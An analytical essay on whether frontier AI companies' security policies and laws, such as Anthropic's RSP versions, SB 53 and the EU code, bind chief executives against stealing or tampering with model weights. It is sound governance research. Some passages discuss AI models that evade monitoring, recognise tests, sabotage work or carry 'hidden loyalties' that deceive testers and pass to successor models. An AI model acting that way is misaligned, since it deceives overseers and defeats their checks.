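Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company to protecting its model weights against a list of attackers that included its own employees. A footnote limited those employees to "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process the weights, so the commitment did not cover the most privileged engineers.

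The definition depended entirely on access and did not account for authority over people who had it. Read literally, it made a chief executive a basic insider if they had no account on those systems and could not request one. The policy therefore covered the executive, but treated them as no more dangerous than a clerk. If the executive ordered an engineer to copy the weights, the engineer would be a sophisticated insider, whom the policy did not cover.

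Anthropic explained the exclusion in the policy's changelog. It thought the main danger from models of that generation was that large numbers of people might get help with weapons, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to drop its refusals, than through theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the weights therefore made little difference to the overall risk. Anthropic was also concerned that AI systems might sabotage its work, which they could do without anyone stealing a model.

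This argument is reasonable when the harm comes from many users, since one thief adds little if thousands of people can already jailbreak the model. It gets weaker as models become more useful to a single person with a secret copy, and as harder jailbreaks make theft the easier route.

In October 2024, Anthropic had published earlier, non-binding plans for its ASL-3 protections. They listed multi-party authorization for the weights alongside detective controls such as central storage and analysis of security logs, manual monitoring of who opened the weights, and decoys such as fake model weights. A decoy produces few false alarms because hardly anyone has a good reason to open it. But a security chief may know which files are fake, and an executive who asks an engineer for the real file never opens the decoy.

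The 2024 plans also included an Executive Risk Council, sponsored by the company's leadership, to oversee the security programmes. The plans described executives as supervising the controls, and that description did not say the controls applied to them too.

### Executives at the cloud providers

Anthropic also runs its models in data centres owned by other companies, including Amazon and Google. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that this probably broke Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic had promised in version 2.2 of the policy to protect against corporate espionage teams. Habryka thought that senior people at a cloud provider could have the weights extracted from their company's machines, and that Anthropic probably could not stop them. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud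 environment and had made no exceptions.

The disagreement depends partly on whether a cloud provider's executive counts as an insider or as part of a corporate espionage team. The policy covers such teams, but the footnote probably excludes an executive who counts as an insider, because they can arrange access to machines that process the weights.

The wording of version 2.2 gives Habryka some support. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", which do not cover an executive at Google or Amazon. The policy also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders because few employees could steal the weights, and that reason is less convincing for a cloud provider with a very large staff. However, a technician who maintains the servers has the same kind of access as an Anthropic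 engineer, so it would be odd to promise protection against one but not the other.

Anthropic's current policy recommends that companies defend their weights against the strongest attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime for the whole industry. Companies inside such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats. Google is both a cloud provider and a rival developer, so if the industry ever had such a regime, Google's executives might no longer count among the attackers to defend against.

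### A recommendation that reaches the chief executive

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. Earlier versions had promised safeguards regardless of what other companies did. The new version separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that honesty about these limits is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow. It also expresses concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

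The clearest statement about executives is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2. The statement is one of the policy's recommendations for the industry, and it applies once AI can do the work of top research teams or dramatically speed it up. A developer should then make a strong argument that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" will not become much more able to cause a catastrophe.

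Anthropic expects that this would require an internal usage policy and "strong internal compartmentalization, controls and/or monitoring" to stop staff from getting around it. Compartmentalization means dividing access so that nobody can reach everything. The recommendation applies to everyone who works for the company, expressly including the chief executive and the engineers with the most privileged access.

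So the recommendation covers both groups that version 2.2 handled badly. But because of the "and/or", a company could follow it by relying on monitoring alone.

A developer with only logs would struggle to make a "strong argument" about theft. Monitoring might cut short a chief executive's secret use of a model, or expose tampering in time, but it can't undo the theft once someone has copied the weights.

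Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 for the same stage, but lists it under a separate heading about users and thieves, who may be backed by a state. The demand concerning employees is additional, which suggests that Anthropic does not think reaching SL4 is enough to protect a company from its own chief executive.

Automated research also makes executives harder to control. Today, an executive needs engineers to carry out an improper order, and any of them may refuse or report it. If AI systems do the engineers' work, the executive may need no human help. The systems might refuse, but the executive may have authority over the people who train them.

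### Anthropic's own plan

Alongside the recommendation, Anthropic lists its own plans for that stage. The main measure concerning insiders is an "eyes on everything" state, a detective control in which the company would keep central logs of all critical AI development. It would use AI to analyse the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that departs from the company's published principles for its models. The list also includes ambitious security research, such as the isolated network and the check on model outputs described earlier, but it does not repeat the recommendation's reference to the chief executive.

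Under certain conditions, the recommendations become commitments. If Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development until it can make the strong argument. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can already make a strong argument of its own, Anthropic promises to match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying development if necessary. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold.

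Anthropic has made another promise that is easier to trigger. It will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safety measure if the measure significantly reduces risk and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost. If a rival took control over the release of its weights away from its own chief executive, Anthropic might therefore have to try to do the same, though it does not promise to delay a model in this case.

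### The threshold arrives early

These measures may already apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold for automated research. The company was judging by how fast its work was advancing and by the models it expected to build next, and had not observed this level of ability in an existing model. A document from the day before stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy lets Anthropic count expected progress.

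The threshold is met if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means fitting two years of normal progress into one. If a normal year multiplied effective scale, which combines computing power with better methods, by nine, a doubled year would multiply it by 81.

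According to Zinner, Anthropic is still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. Its announcement came 52 days before its January 1, 2027 target for the new logging. The policy's reasoning implies that the industry should now have controls that reach chief executives. Anthropic's plan for this stage was not yet complete, and the plan includes no commitment to such controls.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. If the models had crossed it, Anthropic took almost four months to say so. A rule that takes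 effect when the company recognises a level of capability can therefore start late even if nobody acts in bad faith.

### What "eyes on everything" would record

In its public list of safety goals, Anthropic sets a target date of January 1, 2027 for "moving toward" an eyes-on-everything state. Its policy uses a slightly stronger word, "achieve." The company describes such goals as public targets it will grade itself against, and does not treat them as hard commitments.

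If it works, the system should make some insider attacks much harder to hide. An engineer who adds poisoned examples to the training data would leave an entry in a central record, and an AI model could compare that entry with the engineer's assigned work. An executive's private order is unlikely to appear in that record. The public goal also does not specify who would receive an alert about the chief executive, or who could change what the system looks for.

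Anthropic removes details from the public version of its goals, partly to avoid helping attackers, but gives the full version to all full-time employees. This has a good reason: staff can complain if the company quietly drops a goal. However, any full-time insider can also read about planned protections that the company hides from hackers.

Anthropic used to check a representative sample of the data and rewards from the later stages of training against its published principles. In October 2026, it reported that it no longer did this routinely because the check had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A recent repeat also found nothing. The data may have been clean and the other reviews good, but the check would also have found nothing if it couldn't detect tampering. Anthropic could have tested this by planting some bad examples, just as fake requests are used to test approvers.

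Anthropic's broadest goal for strengthening its internal systems against theft and tampering is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 1, 2027. The list now includes the physical security of data centres. Some of the improvements are probably preventive, and the company already has two-person approval and limits on outgoing data. Still, its target for recording what insiders do is six months earlier than its target for these improvements.

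### What outside reviewers could check

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks from its models every three to six months. The chief executive is one of the two people who approve it, so an outsider's opinion is valuable. The appendix on internal monitoring in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes much the same distinction as auditors do, separating "asynchronous monitoring", which reviews activity afterwards, from "blocking interventions", which include the security of the weights and reviews of code changes.

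The misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report covers harm from AI models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. In it, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section for METR.

Anthropic says its assessment might be wrong because its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often than it thinks. An outsider would probably need access to the models or to detailed records of their behaviour to settle either point.

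Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the report. They agreed to do it before Anthropic announced its plans for independent evaluators, and they did not have the level of access those plans describe. They could judge what Anthropic had written about its monitoring, but they could not confirm that the monitoring worked as described. Confirming that would take a test like the one that found unlocked server racks at the NSA. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments, but readers can't know whether a harsher review would have been published intact.

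A more basic limit in applying the review to executives is that the monitoring it covers mostly tracks what AI models do inside the company. Models leave a written trail of nearly everything they do. If monitoring still misses some of their misbehaviour, it is hard to be confident that it would work on people, who can speak in private. But the review did not test that, and a company could watch its staff more closely than its models.

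Anthropic has since given some outsiders more access. Its chief executive reports that embedded evaluators have started work there (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He originally proposed giving evaluators access like an employee's. An evaluator with that access could check whether the log of weight requests includes executives, or watch what happens when somebody submits a request in an executive's name. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support these evaluators, including who would pay them and how to protect their independence.

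The policy bars anyone who reviews the risk reports from having a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, examines whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the controls work. GovAI found that the company's public goals and risk reports improve transparency but still rely largely on what the company reports about itself.

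### Other companies' frameworks

In the frameworks they published in 2025, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI had less to say about insiders than Anthropic does now.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's security levels. It recommended security in line with SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. The framework covers insiders through its reference to RAND, which leaves the same uncertainty about which ranks are included. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind presented these as levels that the whole field should reach.

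OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework required stronger security before the company used models with "High" capabilities. Its examples of security measures included giving people only the access their jobs require, monitoring systems continuously, and commissioning independent audits. Limiting access by job may restrain an engineer, but a chief executive can argue that the job requires access to almost anything.

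Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, only a core research team would have access to a model that posed a high risk. If the risk was critical, Meta would stop development and restrict access to a small number of experts. These limits reduce the number of people who could steal the model, but the framework does not specify who chooses the experts.

In August 2025 xAI set a goal of preventing a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. A disloyal executive fits that description, though xAI probably had hackers in mind.

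None of these four frameworks named the chief executive as someone to guard against. They also predate California's legal requirement that large developers describe how they protect their model weights from insiders.

### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, contains more specific security measures than most company policies. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

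The measures against insider threats include background checks for staff and contractors who have, or might reasonably gain, access to unreleased weights. Companies should also train staff to recognise and report insider threats, confine models so they cannot copy themselves to outside systems, and check training data for signs of tampering. A signatory may use other methods that achieve the same objectives.

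Most of these measures would do little about an established executive. A background check looks for debts or a criminal record before someone gets access, but the chief executive may have founded the company and had access from the start. Training helps more, because the fraud survey suggests that colleagues often expose executives' frauds.

The code's general measures for protecting weights are stronger. They include a register of every device that stores a copy, an alert when someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage, encryption, and confidential computing. Encryption and confidential computing can stop even an executive, depending on who controls the key and the list of approved programs. The code does not require anyone outside the company to share that control.

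### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". The law does not require specific controls, so a company could describe logs, two-person approval or both.

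An executive is an internal party, but the word "unauthorised" leaves the same gap that the CIA's lawyer found in John Deutch's case. If a chief executive may approve any transfer, the company could argue that no transfer the chief executive orders is unauthorised. A framework could close this gap by requiring a second, independent approval for every transfer.

Under SB 53, California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. That is a small sum compared with the value of a frontier model, and the company pays it rather than the executive, as with the fines for bankers' text messages. But the law does make a voluntary promise enforceable if the promise is in the company's SB 53 framework. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so publishing its recommendation about chief executives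 does not by itself make that recommendation enforceable in California.

The whistleblower rules are the most useful part of SB 53 for controlling executives. Large developers must let employees who work on the most serious safety risks report dangers anonymously through an internal channel. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but it need not share a report with anyone accused of wrongdoing in it. At FTX, by contrast, the warning about Alameda's exemption moved up the reporting line towards the man who had ordered the exemption. The law's main limitation is that it protects only some employees, and an engineer on a training team who receives an improper order may not be one of them.

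Anthropic's policy has a similar rule for one official. Staff can report a breach to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, or to at least one executive who does not work under that officer. If the report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no matching rule for reports about the chief executive. A separate policy on reporting and retaliation, which Anthropic updated in March 2026 to add more channels, may cover them.

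### The White House accord

AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. According to Amodei, the accord also advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators.

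An internal safety team works for the people it may need to stop, so an outside auditor is better placed, especially if the board hires the auditor and receives the findings directly. The January standards matter most, because they could settle for the first time whether these companies' controls must apply to their chief executives. If the standards require only monitoring, a company could comply with a system that records an executive's theft but doesn't prevent it.

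### How the documents compare

| Document and date | Who is covered | Recording measures | Preventive measures | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's scale, 2024 | Insiders from SL3 up | Monitored storage, insider-threat programmes | Fewer people with access; physical limits at SL5 | No |
| Anthropic's version 2.2, May 2025 | Staff without access to systems that process weights | Logs, monitoring, decoys for intruders | Access controls, approved software | Company's own commitment, since replaced |
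| Anthropic's version 3.4, industry recommendation, July 2026 | All staff, including the chief executive | Monitoring, as one option | Compartmentalization and controls, as options | Only under certain conditions |
| Anthropic's version 3.4, own plan, July 2026 | Insiders, human and AI | Central logs analysed by AI | Security research; existing protections | Public goals |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Insiders, through RAND's levels | As RAND's levels require | As RAND's levels require | No |
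| OpenAI, April 2025 | Staff in general | Continuous monitoring, audits | Access limited by job | Company's own commitment |
| Meta, February 2025 | Everyone outside a small team | None specific to insiders | Restricted access | Company's own commitment |
| xAI, August 2025 | Non-state thieves | None specific to insiders | None specific to insiders | Company's own commitment |
| EU code, July 2025 | People who have or might gain access | Register of copies, alerts, data checks | Encryption, confidential computing | Voluntary route to meeting a binding law |
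| SB 53, 2026 | "Internal or external parties" | Company chooses | Company chooses | Yes |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Depends on standards due in January 2027 | Outside auditors | Depends on the same standards | No |

An empty or vague entry means that outsiders have no promise to hold the company to, and that an engineer facing an improper order has no public rule to cite. The company may still have the control, because companies keep some security measures secret for good reasons and describe others outside their frameworks. For example, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy does not name two-person approval, although the company reported in 2025 that it used it for access to weights.

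## Who can change or suspend the controls

Almost any control can be changed by somebody. Suppose two people must approve any copy of the weights, and one of them is an outside auditor. In the earlier illustration, such a pair approved an improper request 1.2% of the time. But if the security chief can edit the list of approvers, and has a 20% chance of giving in to pressure from the chief executive, then a chief executive who seeks to change the list instead of persuading the approvers succeeds 20% of the time, however careful the auditor is.

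The company could require a second signature for changes to the list, but someone could then change that requirement. Each new rule also needs someone with the power to amend it, so the company eventually has to trust some people without a further check. It has to decide whether the chief executive should have final authority over the controls.

### Alone, quickly and unseen

A preventive control doesn't bind an executive who can remove it alone, quickly and in secret. Taking away only one of these advantages may not be enough. If nobody hears about a change, an executive can wait out a 30-day delay. If someone switches off the approval rule and a director finds out an hour later, the weights may already be gone. Delay and notice work together if whoever is notified has the power to stop the change. Requiring consent from someone the executive can't dismiss is stronger than either delay or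 notice, because the control can then hold even when the executive is in a hurry and nobody else is watching.

The waiting period before a rule change takes effect has to be long enough for someone to discover the change and stop it. The company can set the length of that period, although it can't control how fast a thief copies the weights. If an outside director reads notices within three days and the board needs another five to meet, a 14-day wait leaves six days to spare. The company can therefore use a log of rule changes to protect the weights, whereas a log of copying usually reveals the theft too late. The waiting period also has to apply to changes in its own length, or the executive could shorten it first.

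### Four ways to lift a control

The most open way to weaken a control is to change the written policy. Executives often have good reasons to do this, because rules go out of date. A company can give outsiders a month to read any change that weakens a control before it takes effect, and let changes that strengthen a control take effect immediately. Someone still has to judge whether a change weakens or strengthens a control. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard and gave its reasons, but an outsider could as easily have read the change as weakening the standard shortly before the company had to meet it.

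An executive can also replace the people who apply the policy instead of changing it. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, and his deputy refused too. The department's third-ranking official carried out the order the same evening, so the two refusals delayed the dismissal by only a few hours. But the dismissal was public, and the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor within two weeks.

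A company can give its approvers fixed terms and let only outside directors dismiss them. It can also bar a new approver from reopening a request that a predecessor rejected, which removes much of the reason to replace an approver.

Exceptions to a policy are harder to see than changes to it, because the text stays the same. FTX exempted one customer, a company its founder owned, from its automatic sales. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires the company either to keep to the safeguards described in its risk reports or to track and report noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. A short exception could therefore begin and end before outsiders read about it. Under a stricter rule, the company would report each exception to an outside director the day it was granted, and the exception would expire within days. No exception could cover a few listed acts, such as copying weights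 out of the company's systems.

The last way to suspend the controls is to declare an emergency. An executive who can both declare one and use the powers that come with it can bypass every other rule. The company can have someone else make the declaration, and have the powers lapse after a day unless an outsider renews them. It can also limit the powers themselves, for example by blocking the emergency account from copying the weights out. One person might be allowed to disconnect a network, lock an account or stop a training run, but releasing the weights would still require the usual approvals.

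### The president and the bomb

The United States applies two-person rules to almost everyone who handles its nuclear weapons, but not to the president, who can order their use. Nobody may be alone with a weapon. In an underground missile control centre, two officers must turn switches at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally the crews of two separate centres must send the command before a missile launches. Many weapons also have permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the right code from arming them. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962.

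Only the US president may order the use of nuclear weapons. Advisers may argue against the order, but none can veto it. The Pentagon's command centre checks the president's identity against a code on a card that the president is supposed to carry. This check does not assess whether the order is sensible.

The main argument for this design is that it saves time. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take less than half as long. After the military detected and confirmed an attack, the president might have only a few minutes to decide. If a second official had to agree, an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing that official or cutting the phone line, and might be more tempted to strike first. Another argument is that voters can at least choose the president. After the Second World War, President Truman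 kept the decision for himself partly because he didn't want generals to make it.

The case against it starts with the president's authority to order a first strike, even with no missile on its way. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but a launch crew sees only a coded message and cannot learn the reasons for it. Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for such a crew in 1973, asked how he could know that an order had come from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

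In the last weeks of Nixon's presidency in 1974, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. He had no legal power to block a nuclear launch, so the safeguard would have worked only if officers had been willing to delay the president's order at his subordinate's request.

Some members of Congress have proposed leaving retaliation to the president but forbidding a first strike unless Congress has declared war. Other reformers would require the defence secretary and the attorney general to confirm a first strike. The president appoints both officials and can dismiss them, so a president could replace one who refused. The requirement might still add some hours and several witnesses, which is more than the present system guarantees.

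The need for speed is a strong argument for letting one person order nuclear retaliation, but a weak one for letting one person order a first strike. A decision to copy an AI model's weights is more like a first strike, because waiting a day does very little harm. An AI company that lets its chief executive release the weights alone makes the same exception that the nuclear system makes for the person at the top, but without the 30-minute deadline that justifies it.

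### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In most companies, the chain of oversight ends with the board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive because, in the board's words, he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman himself and Greg Brockman, the company's president. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time, and investors had no vote on who ran it.

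Within three days Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although he had voted to dismiss Altman. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

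The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman throughout, but the staff could leave, and Microsoft could hire them, which would have left the directors in control of very little. A board may still be able to remove a popular chief executive in other circumstances. These directors gave their employees almost no explanation, and many employees were expecting to sell shares at a price that the crisis put in doubt. A law firm that later reviewed the affair found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. A board with evidence that its chief executive had stolen a model might well have kept the staff's support.

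Even a five-day dismissal would give a board time to change the locks and cancel an order to copy the weights. The longer-term effect is more worrying, because directors at other companies saw what happened to the three directors who left, and the next board may wait for stronger evidence than it can get.

OpenAI has since changed its structure under an agreement it reached with state attorneys general in October 2025. If that structure makes it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price, a sceptic quoted in Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask to modify the agreement. At Meta, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to supervise him.

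### How Anthropic approves and amends

Anthropic's policy specifies who makes which decisions in more detail than most such policies do. The trust in the table is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company.

| Decision | Who makes it | Role of the board and the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a risk report and the plans that depend on it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Both hear of it promptly afterwards |
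| The same, when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Both must approve |
| Changing the policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose | The board approves, in consultation with the trust |
| Interpreting the policy | Responsible Scaling Officer | None specified |
| Choosing outside reviewers of risk reports | The company | The trust must approve, and the company consults the board |

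Anthropic's chief executive can't change the policy alone, which is the most important point in its favour. The process gives the public less protection, since the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Such frequent revisions probably mean the company is correcting mistakes, but they also make it easier to miss a change that weakens the policy.

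Approving risk reports depends on fewer people. It takes two signatures, but the policy doesn't specify who may dismiss the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the chief executive can, the arrangement is close to having two approvers with the same boss. The board and the trust gain a veto only when the comparison with rivals plays "a major role". The officer makes the judgement calls on interpretation, so one of the two people the veto would constrain may decide whether it applies.

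These procedures also govern decisions about developing and releasing models, and cover the controls on the weights only indirectly. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, but it may change the details as long as the replacements are at least as robust. It could therefore replace two-person approval with something it considered equally robust without amending the policy, and the board might first learn of the change from a risk report.

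Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share the full risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. This reduces the number of people who can leak sensitive details, but also the number who can notice that an executive has left something out.

Since April, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and its consent is needed for the choice of reviewer. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its prospectus for selling shares to the public, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither works for the chief executive.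 But the nominations and corporate governance committee includes Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister.

The trust can lose its board majority when one of its seats is empty. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post from shortly before the filing, the trust had filled three of its four seats on the seven-seat board. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and a representative of investors. The chief executive breaks ties, and so would have decided any vote that set the trust's directors against the other three. Anthropic could avoid this by filling vacancies quickly, or by excluding the chief executive from votes about controls on the chief executive.

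Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The chief executive therefore can't use the share without persuading several of the other founders. This constrains him, although they have worked together for years and one of them is his sister.

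Under the original design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this power as a failsafe against the trustees, with a required majority that grows over time. According to loops, the trust's agreement was not public in early October 2026, so outsiders could not check the exact terms. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz interprets the new structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

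If he is right, Anthropic's structure gives formal power to roughly the same coalition that brought Altman back at OpenAI. Whether this is a weakness depends on the dispute. If the trustees behaved badly, the founders and staff could save the company from them. If the trustees were trying to restrain a popular chief executive, they could lose for the same reason OpenAI's directors did, and unlike at OpenAI, the rules would favor their opponents.

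### Models with a hidden loyalty

An executive may not need to take a model's weights out of the company. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the danger that one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. It describes senior executives at AI companies as the most significant threat to a model's security, because they might have, or demand, permission to change how the company trains its models or to use unrestricted ones. An executive could justify the demand as a way to work faster or reduce legal risk. The paper concludes that security must withstand "even the most senior insiders".

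They are especially concerned about hidden loyalties. A model with a hidden loyalty does ordinary work well for everyone, but favours one person's interests when it matters and conceals this from testers. Once AI systems do most of the research, an executive could have them build such a model without involving engineers who might talk. That model would help train its successor and could pass the loyalty on, and after a few generations a government might buy one of its successors for its armed forces. In April 2025 they thought that the deception that researchers could then train into models was basic and easy to discover. That is less reassuring given the later finding that a narrow loyalty can get past testers who see only a model's answers.

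Controls on copying do nothing about this, because no data leaves. Forethought recommends that several people review all the code used in development and that separate teams control separate stages, with humans in charge of each stage even when AI could do the whole job. It also recommends storing a hash of the finished weights in several safe places, so that anyone can check later whether the weights have changed. The hash, like Anthropic's check on model outputs, would expose only tampering that happens after training, so auditors also need the training data, the code and the code's change history.

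The paper supports keeping logs alongside strong preventive controls. A preventive control has to tell a forbidden act from a permitted one at the moment it happens. Finding a software flaw is the first step towards both repairing and attacking it, so a model that refused all such requests would be useless to the people who defend networks, while one that accepted them all would also help attackers. Similarly, advice on winning over legislators could serve ordinary lobbying or an attempt to weaken the courts. A reviewer who knows the person's job and can see several months of requests has a better chance of telling legitimate use from harmful use.

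Such a log is a detective control, so an executive could use their rank to interfere with it. One proposal is that models should alert independent people outside the chain of command when someone asks for help with a coup. Those people would then be warned even if employees were too frightened to report it. The system would also produce false alarms, and the executive must not be able to change the list of recipients.

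A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup could remove the safeguards first. The paper accepts this possibility but argues that the safeguards are still likely to reduce the risk. A company can't rewrite its contract with a government without the government's agreement. It is also harder to justify removing a safeguard that takes little of researchers' time than one they already resent. And many leaders might never plan to seize power but would take an opportunity if one arose. This last argument rests on a guess about psychology, though it is consistent with the fraud survey, in which investigators most often blamed executives' frauds on missing controls.

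### Objections to binding executives

A rival whose chief executive can act alone will sometimes move faster. This disadvantage is limited for controls on the weights, because few acts need outside consent, and hiring, pricing and most research decisions do not. It matters more for training, where extra approvals would slow the daily changes to data and code. Nobody has published a good estimate of that delay. The best available reply, from Forethought, is that companies should spend money now on making such checks quick.

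Deadlock is a more serious worry in an emergency. If a fire threatens the data centre, the outside key-holder might not answer the phone. The company can prepare by getting consent in advance to move encrypted copies of the weights to a named backup site while the key stays where it is. In most other disputes, the weights can stay where they are until the parties agree, without customers noticing. Disputes are harder to handle when doing nothing is dangerous. One person should be able to shut down a model that is helping an attacker, even at the risk of an unnecessary shutdown.

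Others object that binding executives just moves the power to somebody else. An auditor might block a release to win a higher fee, and a government might do it to punish a company for criticising it. Forethought includes heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to attempt a coup, so it would be odd to give any of them sole control. If the veto belonged to an agency whose head the president could dismiss, the president would have final control over it, as with nuclear weapons.

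Part of the answer is joint signing, which lets outsiders refuse without giving them access to the weights. A company can also spread that power. Suppose an outside body wrongly approves 5% of improper requests and wrongly blocks 10% of proper ones. If the company needs the consent of any two out of three such bodies, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of a wrongful approval is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007, or about 0.7%

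and the same calculation with 0.1 gives a 2.8% chance of a wrongful block. Both are lower than with one body. The improvement would be smaller if all three bodies took their lead from the same government, or relied on the same report from the company.

Shareholders may feel they are paying for a chief executive who can act, and some evidence supports them. Lichtenberg cites data showing that technology companies with more than one class of shares, an arrangement that usually keeps founders in control, beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market. Companies with one class trailed comparable stocks by 2.4 points. Perhaps strong founders run companies better, or perhaps only the most promising companies can persuade investors to accept few votes. But share prices don't measure harm to people outside the company.

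Company law already stops chief executives from doing some things on their own, such as selling the whole business, and few investors object. A rule that stops them from copying the model weights on their own protects the asset that shareholders paid for. At Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects. Its prospectus says that buyers of ordinary shares generally won't be able to influence any vote. Investors who accept those terms have already agreed to let other people decide how much freedom the chief executive has.
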